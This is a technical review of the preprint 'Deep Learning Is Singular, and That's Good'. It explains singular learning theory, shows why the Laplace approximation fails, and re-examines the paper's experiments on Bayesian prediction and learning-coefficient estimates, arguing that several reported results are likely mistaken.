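# "Deep Learning Is Singular, and That's Good": its experiments on the Laplace approximation, Bayesian prediction and effective parameter counts

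## Why does the Laplace approximation break down for neural networks?

Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many different parameter settings give identical predictions. Sumio Watanabe developed it from the late 1990s onwards using algebraic geometry. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, an October 2020 preprint by Murfet, Wei and four colleagues at the University of Melbourne, made the case for the theory to deep-learning researchers. It argues that neural networks break the assumptions of classical statistics and generalise well partly for that reason. The journal version (Wei, Murfet and colleagues, 2022) uses η where the preprint uses λ.

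The paper criticizes the Laplace approximation, a standard shortcut that replaces a complicated probability distribution over weights with a Gaussian. Explaining why it fails requires a few definitions.

### Regular and singular models

A network with weights w turns an input x into an output f(x, w). Adding Gaussian noise of unit variance makes it a statistical model p(y|x, w), a bell curve centred on f(x, w). The likelihood is the probability density that the weights w give to the n observed outputs. It equals exp(−nL(w)), where L(w) is the average training loss. A prior φ(w) expresses which weights seem plausible before any data arrive. Multiplying the two and normalising gives the posterior, the distribution over weights once the data are in:

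p(w | data) = exp(−nL(w)) φ(w) / Z, with Z = ∫ exp(−nL(w)) φ(w) dw.

The constant Z is the marginal likelihood, and Bayesian model comparison prefers the model with the larger Z.

The Kullback-Leibler function K(w) measures how far the model at w is from the distribution that produced the data. With Gaussian noise, it is half the mean squared distance between f(x, w) and the true function. K(w) is zero exactly on W₀, the set of true parameters. The (i, j) entry of the Fisher information matrix I(w) is the average of ∂log p/∂wᵢ times ∂log p/∂wⱼ, so the matrix measures how strongly the predictions respond to small changes in the weights. At a true parameter, I(w) equals the Hessian of K, the matrix of second derivatives.

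A model is singular if it is not regular. It is regular if different weights always give different predictions and the Fisher information matrix I(w) is positive definite, meaning that every small change in the weights changes the predictions to first order.

The simplest singular network has two linear layers, y = BAx + noise, where A and B are 3×3 matrices with 18 weights in total. Statisticians call this model reduced-rank regression, and the last two layers have the same form in half of the paper's prediction experiments. Only the product BA affects the output, so for any invertible matrix G, the weights (GA, BG⁻¹) give the same predictions as (A, B). If T is the true matrix and the inputs are standard normal, K is half the sum of the squared entries of BA − T.

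### The determinant in the Laplace approximation

Write ℓ(w) = −nL(w) + log φ(w) for the logarithm of the unnormalised posterior, and ŵ for its peak. The first derivatives of ℓ vanish at the peak, so a second-order expansion leaves

ℓ(w) ≈ ℓ(ŵ) − ½ (w − ŵ)ᵀ H (w − ŵ),

where H is the Hessian of −ℓ at ŵ. Exponentiating gives a Gaussian with mean ŵ and covariance H⁻¹. The integral of a Gaussian is a textbook formula, and it yields

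−log Z ≈ nL(ŵ) − log φ(ŵ) − (d/2) log 2π + ½ log det H,

with d the number of weights. The approximation therefore divides by the determinant of the Hessian, once in the covariance and once in Z.

Each observation adds curvature, so for large n, H is close to n·I(ŵ). Factoring n out of the d×d determinant gives nᵈ, so ½ log det H becomes (d/2) log n + ½ log det I(ŵ). Dropping every term that stays bounded as n grows leaves nL(ŵ) + (d/2) log n, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Mattei (2019), in *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty*, uses the same derivation and names the two conditions that practitioners violate most often: ŵ must lie in the interior of the parameter space, and the Fisher matrix must be invertible.

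Under the BIC, every weight adds a penalty of ½ log n, about 3.5 at n = 1000, whether or not it affects the network's output. Taken at face value, this means one should almost never choose a deep network. Murfet and colleagues reply that the BIC's derivation does not apply, because det I is zero.

Even a single ReLU unit has a singular Hessian at its true parameters. ReLU returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so for positive w the function q·ReLU(wx) equals qw·ReLU(x). Doubling w and halving q therefore leaves the function unchanged. If the true function is ReLU(x), then K is a constant times (wq − 1)², and W₀ is the hyperbola wq = 1. At the true parameter (w, q) = (a, 1/a), the Hessian is proportional to the matrix with rows (1/a², 1) and (1, a²). Its determinant is 1 − 1 = 0, and the eigenvector with eigenvalue zero is (a, −1/a), which is tangent to the hyperbola.

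The preprint's appendix proves the general statement. Multiplying a hidden ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant, leaves f unchanged. Differentiating with respect to the constant gives a linear relation among the derivatives of f, and the rows of I(w) satisfy the same relation. So I(w) is degenerate whenever at least one hidden weight or bias is nonzero, and the Hessian of K has a zero eigenvalue at every true parameter that meets this condition.

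A standard normal prior adds 1 to every curvature, which can make H invertible again but doesn't fix the underlying problem. The curvature along a flat direction is then about 1, whereas the BIC derivation assumes it is proportional to n. The Gaussian also spreads along a straight line, while W₀ bends. In the 3×3 example, moving from (A, B) to (A + U, B + V) changes the product by BU + VA + VU, so the flat directions are those with BU + VA = 0. The Gaussian scatters samples along them as widely as the prior allows, and the leftover VU is then of order one however much data there is. The true posterior curves along W₀ and avoids this error. This mechanism is consistent with the very poor predictions that the Melbourne group measured for Laplace.

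This failure is well known among researchers who work on Bayesian neural networks. *Walking on the Fiber* (2025) points out that the Hessian of an over-parameterised network is often not positive definite, in which case no valid Gaussian exists. Practitioners now substitute the Gauss-Newton matrix, which uses only first derivatives and cannot have negative eigenvalues. *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* (2026) describes another fix, the linearised Laplace approximation, which researchers introduced in 2019 to counter "severe underfitting". It replaces the network with its linear expansion around ŵ when making predictions. In the 3×3 example, this removes VU, the term that caused the problem. These fixes can give usable error bars, but they do not make the (d/2) log n penalty valid.

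### Counting parameters by volume

Watanabe's replacement for d/2 comes from the amount of room that nearly true weights occupy. Let V(t) be the prior volume of the set where K(w) < t. As t shrinks to zero,

V(t) ≈ c·t^λ,

in some models with an extra power of log(1/t). The exponent λ is the learning coefficient; algebraic geometers call it the real log canonical threshold. The formal definition in the paper gives the same number: −λ is the largest pole of the function ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw. In a regular model λ = d/2, and in a singular model with W₀ nonempty it is at most d/2, so 2λ behaves like an effective number of parameters. It need not be a whole number.

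Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, illustrate the law with two functions of two weights. For K = w₁² + w₂², the nearly true set is a disc of radius √t and area πt, so λ = 1, the value expected from the parameter count. For K = w₁²w₂⁴, the set is a cross along the two coordinate axes. Its area within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1 is 8t^(1/4) − 4t^(1/2), so λ = 1/4. At t = 0.0001, the disc has an area of 0.0003, while the cross has an area of 0.76 out of a possible 4. Reducing t by a factor of 10,000 shrinks the disc's area by the same factor, but the cross's area by a factor of only about 10.

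λ depends on how fast K grows away from W₀ as well as on the dimension of W₀. In the second example, W₀ consists of two lines in the plane, so its codimension (the number of weights minus the dimension of W₀) is 1. If K grew quadratically away from both lines, λ would be 1/2. But at a typical point on the line w₂ = 0, K grows as the fourth power of the distance from the line, which lowers λ to 1/4. Half the codimension is therefore only an upper bound on λ.

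For the 3×3 linear network, the bound is exact when T has rank 3. In that case, BA = T implies that B is invertible and A = B⁻¹T. W₀ therefore has one point for each invertible B, so it is a smooth surface of dimension 9. The prediction changes in the remaining 18 − 9 = 9 directions, and K is quadratic in all of them, so λ = 9/2 = 4.5, compared with the 9 expected from the parameter count.

λ takes more care to calculate when the true matrix has lower rank. Kurumadani (2024), in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, lists reduced-rank regression among the models with exact learning coefficients, and credits Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe with deriving the coefficients for this model in 2005. For 3×3 matrices and a true matrix of rank r, their formula reduces to λ = ((3 + r)(9 − r) + e)/8, with e = 1 for even r and e = 0 for odd r. This agrees with a result in *Geometry of the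 Fibers of the Multiplication Map* (Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi, 2024) that λ is exactly half the codimension of W₀ for linear networks of any depth.

| Rank of the true matrix | Dimension of W₀ | Codimension | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 4.5 |

The top row can be checked by hand. If BA = 0 and A has rank a, then B must vanish on the a-dimensional range of A. Such pairs form a family of dimension a(6 − a) + 3(3 − a), which is 9, 11, 11 and 9 for a = 0, 1, 2 and 3. W₀ therefore contains two 11-dimensional pieces that meet, and is not a smooth surface.

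The paper's appendix on this model covers only the full-rank case. It describes W₀ as the pairs with det B ≠ 0 and A = B⁻¹T, which is correct at rank 3. With T = 0, that description includes only the pairs with A = 0 and B invertible, a 9-dimensional set, and would give λ = 4.5 instead of 3.5. The appendix gives a valid example of a singular model with a smooth W₀, but W₀ becomes singular at lower ranks.

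Extra width raises the learning coefficient much less than it raises d/2. Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) tabulates theoretical values for a larger version with six inputs, six outputs and a true matrix of rank 3. Going from three hidden units to six doubles the number of weights from 36 to 72, which raises d/2 from 18 to 36, while the learning coefficient rises from 13.5 to 17.

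### Why the exponent outweighs flatness

Deep-learning researchers have long suspected that "flat" minima, where the loss curves gently, generalise better than sharp ones. The volume law puts that idea in its place. Suppose K = c₁w₁² + … + c_k w_k² near a true parameter, with k of the d weights mattering. Then V(t) is proportional to t^(k/2)/√(c₁⋯c_k). As the next step of the theory makes clear, n data points pick out weights with K below about 1/n, and

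−log V(1/n) = (k/2) log n + ½ log(c₁⋯c_k) + constant.

The curvatures add a fixed amount to the penalty, while the contribution from the number of curved directions, k, grows with n. Making one direction a hundred times sharper adds 2.3 whatever the value of n. An additional curved direction adds 3.5 at n = 1000 and 6.9 at n = 1,000,000. In a regular model k = d for every solution, so only curvature is left to distinguish two minima, and the flatness argument is valid.

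Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1997 measure of flatness compares V(t) with t^(d/2). If k = d, the tolerance t cancels and the measure depends only on the curvatures. If k < d, as in a singular model, a term ((d − k)/2) log t remains, so the measure depends on an arbitrary tolerance and tends to minus infinity as the tolerance shrinks.

The Hessian also changes when the network is reparameterised. *Calibrating your confidence* (2026) criticises the Laplace approximation on these grounds, because different versions of the same solution get different approximate posteriors. For the ReLU unit above, the nonzero eigenvalue of the Hessian is proportional to a² + 1/a², so moving from a = 1 to a = 10 makes the minimum 50 times sharper without changing any prediction. The exponent is 1/2 at both points, and Lau and colleagues prove that it stays the same under any smooth, invertible change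 of coordinates.

All this applies when n is large. At n = 1000, increasing λ by one adds log n ≈ 6.9 to the free energy, and a hundredfold increase in curvature along three directions adds the same amount. For a finite dataset, flatness could still decide between two solutions with similar values of λ.

### The laws λ/n and C/n

The free energy is F(n) = −log Z for n data points. Subtract the part of it that comes from the irreducible noise in the data, and what remains is roughly −log ∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw. Weights with K well above 1/n contribute almost nothing, so the integral is about V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ). Hence on average

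F(n) = nS + λ log n + smaller terms,

where S is the entropy of the noise. The full proof has to control the random difference between the training loss and its average, which this sketch ignores. With λ in place of d/2, the BIC penalty for the 3×3 network at n = 1000 and full rank falls from 62 to 31.

The increments of F also give the error of Bayesian prediction. The Bayes predictive distribution averages p(y|x, w) over the whole posterior. F(n + 1) − F(n) is minus the logarithm of the density that this average gave to the next observation, so its expected value is S plus the generalisation error G(n), the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth to the prediction. (The preprint's sketch leaves out S.) Since λ log(n + 1) − λ log n is close to λ/n, the expected G(n) is λ/n to leading order. The λ/n law still needs its own proof, because the terms neglected in F could in principle affect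 its increments. The paper relies on Watanabe's 2009 textbook for that proof.

Predicting instead with a single set of weights, either the maximum-likelihood estimate or the peak of the posterior (the MAP estimate), gives an expected error of C/n, where C comes from the maximum of a random process over the set of true parameters, W₀. Noise in the data makes some points of W₀ appear to fit better than others. A point estimate selects the point that appears best, while averaging reduces the effect of the noise. (The journal version misprints the C/n formula as applying to the Bayes prediction.) In regular models, λ = C = d/2, so both methods have the same expected error. In singular models, C is generally larger than λ, and *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (2025) repeats the conclusion that Bayesian prediction then achieves the smaller loss.

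In the 3×3 network, Bayesian averaging doesn't always predict better than maximum likelihood. The product BA can be any 3×3 matrix, so maximum likelihood amounts to ordinary least squares with nine coefficients, and C = 4.5 whatever the rank of the truth. Bayesian averaging does modestly better at rank 0, where λ = 3.5, and at rank 1, where λ = 4. At ranks 2 and 3, λ is also 4.5, so the advantage disappears to leading order. Redundant weights make the raw parameter count too high, but Bayesian averaging can beat ordinary least squares in this network only if the truth is also simpler than the model allows.

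Both laws require the truth to be realisable, so that W₀ is not empty. Kurumadani also requires K to be analytic (equal to a convergent power series near each true parameter) and the prior to be positive on W₀. Watanabe's *A Limit Theorem in Singular Regression Problem* (2009) also requires the parameter set to be closed and bounded. The laws hold in the limit of large n, with no guarantee about how large n must be. They apply to the exact posterior. Watanabe's review *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) notes that variational Bayes, which fits a simpler distribution in place of the posterior, has a different coefficient in front of log n.

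ReLU networks fail the analyticity condition. The preprint gives a minimal example that compares a ReLU shifted by b with an unshifted one, for inputs uniform between −N and N. Up to a constant factor, K is Nb² − (2/3)b³ for positive b and Nb² − (1/3)b³ for negative b, so its third derivative jumps at b = 0. The theorems therefore do not strictly cover the ReLU networks in the paper's experiments, although Murfet and colleagues found that a smooth substitute for ReLU gave nearly the same estimates of λ.

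## Did averaging over the posterior predict better than Laplace or a single set of weights?

Because C is generally larger than λ in singular models, averaging over the posterior should predict better than a single set of weights. The full average is intractable for neural networks, so Murfet and colleagues tested whether a crude version helps. They trained small networks, froze most of the weights and averaged over those in the last one or two layers.

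### The design

The networks have three inputs and three outputs. The first part, g, is a ReLU network with one or five hidden layers of five units each. Its three outputs feed a two-layer head, which computes either BAx (the linear head) or B ReLU(Ax) (the ReLU head), where A and B are 3×3 matrices. In the main experiment, the true function is another network of the same architecture, with random weights from PyTorch's default initialisation. The inputs are standard normal, and the noise has unit variance.

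Each training set goes through three steps:

1. Gradient descent trains the whole network on the mean squared error for 5000 passes through the data. Murfet and colleagues call the result the MAP estimate. Their description mentions no penalty for the prior, so it is closer to a maximum-likelihood fit.
2. They freeze g, put a standard normal prior on the weights of the head, and draw 1000 samples of those weights. The samples cover either both A and B (18 weights) or B alone (9 weights), with A frozen too. The MCMC samples come from the No-U-Turn Sampler, which uses gradients to move efficiently through the posterior. The Laplace samples come from a Gaussian centred on the trained weights.
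3. They average the 1000 predicted densities and estimate G(n) on 10,000 test points.

They repeat this for 30 training sets of each size n and fit a straight line to the average G(n) against 1/n. The line passes through the origin because the truth is realisable. A fitted slope of 5 means an error of about 0.005 at n = 1000.

"Deep Learning Is Singular, and That's Good" predicted this order, from worst to best: two-layer Laplace, last-layer Laplace, MAP, last-layer MCMC, two-layer MCMC. The paper predicted that two-layer Laplace would fail because the model is singular in A and B together, and that two-layer MCMC would do best because it comes closest to the full posterior average.

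### The fitted slopes

| Method | 1 hidden layer, linear head | 5 hidden layers, linear head | 1 hidden layer, ReLU head | 5 hidden layers, ReLU head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer Laplace | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Last-layer Laplace | 2,155 | 2,039 | 1,121 | 1,416 |
| MAP | 10.71 | 1.44 | 5.34 | 1.98 |
| Last-layer MCMC | 6.41 | 1.30 | 3.15 | 1.47 |
| Two-layer MCMC | 9.71 | 1.29 | 3.12 | 0.84 |

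Both versions of MCMC beat MAP in all four architectures, by 9% to 58%. The straight line describes their errors well, with R² (the share of variation the line explains) between 0.89 and 0.99.

Murfet and colleagues were surprised that last-layer MCMC often did better than two-layer MCMC, and suggest that the sampler has more trouble with the singular two-layer posterior. In this table, last-layer MCMC does better only once, with one hidden layer and a linear head. The table gives no standard errors for the slopes, so the differences between 3.12 and 3.15 and between 1.29 and 1.30 probably mean nothing. The advantage of last-layer MCMC is much clearer in two further sets of runs.

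One set of experiments trained the networks on minibatches of 32 examples instead of the full dataset. The other made the truth non-realisable by applying a random head directly to the inputs, without g, and included an intercept in the fitted line.

| Runs and method | 1 hidden layer, linear head | 5 hidden layers, linear head | 1 hidden layer, ReLU head | 5 hidden layers, ReLU head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
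| Minibatch: last-layer Laplace | 1,769 | 1,944 | infinite | 1,005 |
| Minibatch: MAP | infinite | 14.12 | 35.65 | 6.26 |
| Minibatch: last-layer MCMC | 20.68 | 9.17 | 10.68 | 3.53 |
| Minibatch: two-layer MCMC | 36.72 | 13.73 | 22.18 | 4.65 |
| Non-realisable: last-layer Laplace | 30.69 | −33.82 | 38.63 | −5.68 |
| Non-realisable: MAP | 12.95 | 1.20 | 8.56 | 1.65 |
| Non-realisable: last-layer MCMC | 7.38 | 0.80 | 5.38 | 1.14 |
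| Non-realisable: two-layer MCMC | 11.09 | 0.81 | 5.99 | 0.79 |

Minibatch training made every MAP and MCMC slope worse, but it hurt MAP more than last-layer MCMC. With one hidden layer and a ReLU head, for example, the MAP slope rose from 1.7 to 3.3 times the last-layer MCMC slope. Last-layer MCMC beat two-layer MCMC in all four minibatch runs.

In the non-realisable runs with five hidden layers, R² is between 0.09 and 0.28 for MAP and MCMC, so the error barely follows 1/n and the slopes carry little information. With one hidden layer, R² is at least 0.80.

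The preprint's third set of extra results, for a non-realisable truth with minibatch training, matches the full-batch results to six decimal places in every row. This is almost certainly a copying error. The minibatch table is more likely to be the copy, because it lists a finite MAP slope for every architecture, while according to the caption of the minibatch plot, some MAP points are missing because the estimated probabilities were too close to zero. So the preprint has usable slopes for three of its four combinations of truth and training method.

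### The last-layer Laplace result is probably a mistake

Murfet and colleagues conclude that their experiments confirm the Laplace approximation performs poorly. Their design means that singularity can't explain the poor performance for the last layer, a problem they do not raise.

With g and A frozen, each input reaches the last layer as a fixed vector z of three numbers, and the model is y = Bz + noise. The negative log posterior is then, up to a constant,

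½ Σ |yᵢ − Bzᵢ|² + ½ |B|²,

where |B|² is the sum of the squared entries of B. This is ordinary Bayesian linear regression. The expression is quadratic in B, so the posterior is exactly Gaussian, and the second-order expansion behind the Laplace approximation has no error. Each row of B has the Hessian S = I + Σ zᵢzᵢᵀ, which the prior makes invertible even if the features are redundant. A correct implementation centred on the peak would draw from the same distribution as last-layer MCMC.

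The trained weights are not exactly at the peak, because the training left out the prior. That changes little. Suppose that the Gaussian has the right covariance but some other centre B̂. The averaged prediction at z is then a Gaussian with mean B̂z and variance 1 + s in each output, where s = zᵀS⁻¹z. If e is the squared distance between B̂z and the true mean, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is

e/2 − es/2 + ¾s² + smaller terms.

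The first term is the error of the single set of weights B̂. s averages at most 3/n over the training inputs, so when e also shrinks like 1/n, the other terms shrink like 1/n². Last-layer Laplace should therefore have almost the same fitted slope as MAP, but its reported slopes are between 200 and 1,400 times larger.

Murfet and colleagues expected last-layer Laplace to be "sound" but still worse than MAP. It performed far worse than MAP, and they took this result to be in line with their expectations.

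The errors suggest that the covariance may not be shrinking with more data, as it would in a correct implementation. In the non-realisable runs, the last-layer Laplace error shows almost no trend in 1/n (R² between 0.0004 and 0.06), and two of the four slopes are negative. The R² values in the main experiment are higher, at 0.74 to 0.81, but those lines pass through the origin. Under one common definition of R² for such lines, a constant error gives an R² of 0.75 if the values of 1/n are evenly spaced from near zero.

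One possible cause is a missing factor of n. If the code computed the Hessian of the average loss instead of the summed loss, the covariance would be about n times too large. Then, at every sample size, s would be up to 3 and the error would stay near 1. A mistake in inverting the matrix or arranging the sampled weights could also raise the error. This could be checked in the group's public code repository, RLCT.

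At least for the linear head, however, the two-layer Laplace approximation doesn't exist, because the Hessian has no inverse at the peak of the posterior. For any rotation R, the weights (RA, BRᵀ) have the same product BA and the same sum of squares as (A, B), so neither the likelihood nor the prior changes. Rotations in three dimensions have three degrees of freedom, so the peak is normally a three-dimensional surface, and the Hessian has three zero eigenvalues there. The prior adds 1 to the curvature in every direction, but at the peak the likelihood contributes exactly −1 in these three.

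This argument does not apply to the ReLU head, which has no rotation symmetry. Its only continuous symmetry is the rescaling of each unit, and the prior removes it by favouring one scale. Yet the two-layer slopes are infinite for this head too. Murfet and colleagues attribute the failures to numerical instability from a degenerate Hessian. A Hessian that omitted the prior would be degenerate in all four architectures, so the code may have contributed to the failures here too.

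### What the advantage of MCMC measures

The same formula suggests that averaging over the posterior explains little of the favourable result. If B̂ is the mean of the last-layer posterior, then e/2 is the error of predicting with that mean alone, and averaging changes it only at order 1/n². For one hidden layer with a linear head, where last-layer MCMC has a slope of 6.41, averaging should reduce the error by about 2% at n = 100, whereas the reported gap between MAP and last-layer MCMC is 40%.

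Nearly all of that gap must therefore come from the centre of the distribution. The posterior mean is the ridge regression solution, which is the least-squares fit of B to the frozen features with a penalty on large weights. Gradient descent had no such penalty and may also have stopped short of the minimum. Minibatch training leaves the weights jittering around a minimum, and refitting the last layer removes part of that jitter, which would help to explain why the gap was larger after minibatch training. The right control would have been a ridge regression on the frozen features, which gives a single set of weights and, by this calculation, would have matched last-layer MCMC almost exactly.

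Averaging can matter more with two layers. *Theoretical Analysis of Bayesian Matrix Factorization* notes that in models where many parameters give the same function, full Bayesian estimation regularises much more strongly than MAP. That should help here, because PyTorch's small initial weights put the true head close to zero. With a linear head, the possible gain is limited, since for fixed features C is 4.5 and λ is at least 3.5. The gains over MAP with full-batch training are 9% and 11% for the linear head, and 42% and 58% for the ReLU head. The ReLU results are therefore the better evidence for averaging, although the experiment can't separate the effect of averaging from that of adding a prior.

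The networks with five hidden layers are also a weak test because their true outputs vary far less than the noise. PyTorch draws each weight uniformly between −1/√k and 1/√k, where k is the number of inputs to the layer, so a weight has variance 1/(3k). On average, each weight matrix therefore divides the squared difference between the signals from two inputs by three, apart from the effects of changes in width, which cancel over the whole network. ReLU can only shrink the difference further. With eight weight matrices, the combined variance of the three true outputs is on average at most 3/3⁸, or about 0.0005, while the noise has variance 1 in each output.

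The truth in these runs is therefore almost constant. Estimating three constants by least squares gives a slope of 3/2, and MAP with the linear head gives 1.44. In the journal version, Murfet and colleagues suggest that MCMC has a smaller advantage in the deeper networks because it covers only the last layers and so falls short of the full Bayesian prediction. The nearly constant truth is a simpler explanation, because it leaves little for any method to learn.

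### Nobody compared the slopes with λ

The experiment compares methods with one another and does not test the λ/n law. The preprint's tables label the fitted slope "learning coefficient" but give no theoretical λ to compare it with. It is also unclear which λ would be the right one. The law for the whole network requires averaging over all the weights, and the law for the head alone treats the head's inputs as given, whereas here g was trained on the same data. With the linear head, the two-layer MCMC slopes are 9.71 and 1.29, one above and one below the head's own λ of 4.5.

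According to a footnote in the journal version, the group knew of no experimental verification of the law except the one for simple reduced-rank regression in Watanabe's 2009 textbook. Watanabe's *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007) reports such an experiment, on a model with six inputs, six outputs and a true matrix of rank 3. Watanabe used 25 training sets of 500 points each and sampled all the weights with the Metropolis method, an older form of MCMC, keeping 2000 samples per training set.

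| Hidden units | Error if λ were d/2 | Theoretical λ/n | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.036 | 0.027 | 0.0284 |
| 4 | 0.048 | 0.030 | 0.0308 |
| 5 | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.0330 |
| 6 | 0.072 | 0.034 | 0.0350 |

The measured errors are 3% to 5% above the theoretical values. The standard deviation between training sets is 0.007 to 0.009, so the standard error of each average is 0.0015 to 0.0018. All four averages therefore agree with the theory. With six hidden units, the error predicted from the parameter count is twice the measured one, a gap of about 20 standard errors.

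This is good evidence against counting raw parameters, but weaker evidence for the exact value of λ. With six hidden units, BA can be any 6×6 matrix, and least squares with 36 coefficients has an expected error of 0.036. The measured error of 0.0350 is compatible with both 0.036 and the theoretical 0.034. Watanabe also used only one sample size, so the experiment tests the size of the error but not whether it falls as 1/n.

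### Evidence from larger networks

Other researchers have had better results with last-layer Laplace. Kristiadi and colleagues argued in 2020 that being Bayesian "even just a bit" fixes overconfidence in ReLU networks, and they used a Laplace approximation on the final layer to do it. Murfet and colleagues cite this work as similar in spirit to their own and followed its choice of code for the Hessian. They object that Kristiadi and colleagues never define what fixing overconfidence means, which they think should be a statement about G(n). Still, one would expect a last-layer Laplace approximation to be useful, given the linear-regression argument.

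Bayesian methods still have a mixed record in practice. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient* (2026) lists the Laplace approximation among several methods that often perform poorly, require too much computation, or both. It describes deep ensembles as the gold standard for performance, but says they require a prohibitive amount of computation and that attempts to match them with less have only partly succeeded. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, each trained from a different random start. The success of deep ensembles supports averaging over different solutions, but it does not test the λ/n law either, because the networks are not samples from a posterior.

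## Can the effective number of parameters be measured, and were the paper's estimates right?

Testing the λ/n law on a neural network requires an independent value of λ. Measuring volumes directly is impractical even for 21 weights, because random draws almost never land close enough to the set of true parameters. Watanabe found a way to get λ from the losses that an MCMC sampler records. Murfet and colleagues applied it to small ReLU networks and reported values slightly above 0.5, but a direct calculation gives 5, 6.5 and 8 for the same networks.

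### Reading λ from the temperature

A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power β, the inverse temperature, so its density is proportional to exp(−nβL_n(w)) φ(w), where L_n is the training loss. Lowering β lets the weights wander further from W₀, and λ determines how much the average loss then rises. By the volume law, the prior volume with K between t and t + dt is proportional to t^(λ−1) dt. Tempering multiplies this by about exp(−nβt). The result is a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so

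average of nL_n(w) ≈ nL_n(w₀) + λ/β,

where w₀ is a true parameter. The estimator follows from this line:

1. Choose several values of β near 1/log n.
2. At each β, draw samples from the tempered posterior and average nL_n(w) over them.
3. Plot the averages against 1/β and fit a straight line. Its slope is the estimate of λ.
4. Repeat with fresh training sets and average the slopes.

The intercept absorbs nL_n(w₀), so the method doesn't require knowing the true distribution. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* proves that the slope converges to λ when β is a constant multiple of 1/log n. Convergence is slow, with an error of order 1/√(log n). Noise in the data also adds a random term of order √(λ/β) to the average. Raising the temperature (lowering β) makes this term small relative to λ/β, which is why the method doesn't use the ordinary posterior at β = 1.

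Watanabe tested the estimator on the earlier six-input, six-output reduced-rank model, again with a true matrix of rank 3. He used 100 training sets of 500 points and two temperatures, β = 1/log n and 1.5/log n. He ran a Metropolis sampler, discarded the first 50,000 steps, and then kept one sample every 100 steps until he had 2000. He sampled only at the first temperature and reweighted those samples to get the average at the second.

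| Hidden units | Half the number of weights | True λ | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.50 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 9.93 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 18 | 13.5 | 13.44 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 24 | 15 | 14.69 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 30 | 16 | 15.74 | 0.66 |
| 6 | 36 | 17 | 16.53 | 0.88 |

The estimates are within 3% of the true values. With 100 training sets, the estimates for four or more hidden units are about four to five standard errors too low, so the estimator has a small downward bias there. Watanabe attributes this bias to terms that grow more slowly than log n. Reduced-rank regression is also a favourable case for the estimator, because the random term of order √(λ/β) vanishes in this model.

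*Learning under Singularity* (2024) uses a different estimator, which gives 6.33 for a reduced-rank model whose true λ is 6. That model has 21 weights, the same number as the ReLU network the Melbourne group tested.

### The reported estimates

The network in Murfet and colleagues' test has two inputs, one output and H = 5 hidden units:

f(x, w) = c + Σ qᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ).

Each unit has four weights, and the constant c brings the total to 21. The inputs are uniform on the square [−1, 1]². The true function uses m = 3, 4 or 5 of the units, each with qᵢ = 1, bᵢ = −1/3 and a unit vector wᵢ. The vectors point in m equally spaced directions, so the function is zero around the centre of the square and rises towards the edges.

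Each training set has n = 1000 points, and the prior is normal with standard deviation 50. After 1000 discarded steps, the No-U-Turn Sampler drew 20,000 samples at each of five values of β centred on 1/log(20,000). The journal version adds that the group used three training sets. The group repeated the test with SiLU, a smooth function set to be very close to ReLU.

| Units in the truth | ReLU estimate | ReLU spread | SiLU estimate | SiLU spread |
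|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.526 | 0.027 | 0.522 | 0.026 |
| 4 | 0.540 | 0.025 | 0.539 | 0.021 |
| 5 | 0.555 | 0.002 | 0.556 | 0.021 |

Murfet and colleagues concluded that λ rises with the complexity of the truth. They also concluded that K does not behave like a quadratic form near W₀, since a quadratic form would give λ = 8 at m = 5, more than ten times the estimate.

The data support the first conclusion only weakly. The ReLU estimate rises by 0.029 between m = 3 and m = 5, which is about the size of most of the spreads. If the spreads are standard deviations over the three training sets, the rise is less than twice its standard error. The SiLU estimates rise in the same order, but ReLU and SiLU are so similar that this adds little independent evidence.

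### The true values are 5, 6.5 and 8

λ can be worked out by hand for these ReLU networks, although neither version of the paper does so. Each unit is active on one side of a line, where its input wᵢ·x + bᵢ is positive. On that side, the derivatives of f with respect to the unit's two input weights and its bias are qx₁, qx₂ and q. The derivative with respect to q is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, which is a combination of the other three. So each unit contributes three independent functions instead of four, and c contributes the constant function.

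At m = 5 this makes 16 functions. They are linearly independent because the five lines are distinct and all cross the square. If a combination of the functions is zero everywhere, it has no jump or bend at any of the lines, so all its coefficients must be zero. The Hessian of K at a true parameter contains the average products of these derivatives, so it has rank 16. W₀ has dimension 5, one for the rescaling of each unit, as Murfet and colleagues note. The rank and this dimension add up to 21, the number of parameters, so K grows quadratically in every direction that leaves W₀, and λ = 16/2 = 8.

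The network has spare units when m = 3 or 4. A spare unit can have a bias so negative that it never activates on the square. All four of its weights can then move without changing the output, so it adds nothing to λ. Each of the m lines still needs a unit, so λ = (3m + 1)/2, which is 5 at m = 3 and 6.5 at m = 4.

Murfet and colleagues were therefore right that λ rises with the complexity of the truth. It rises by 1.5 per unit, about a hundred times the increase in their estimates. They were wrong that K is not quadratic at m = 5. Their appendix also cites these estimates as evidence that ReLU networks are much more degenerate than the rescaling symmetry alone would imply. At m = 5 the rescaling symmetry accounts for all of the degeneracy, lowering λ from 10.5 to 8. (The journal version misprints 10.5 as 10.75.)

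### Where the value of one half may come from

A model whose only parameter is a constant has λ = 1/2, and all six estimates are just above that. Most of the sampler's draws may have been networks with constant output.

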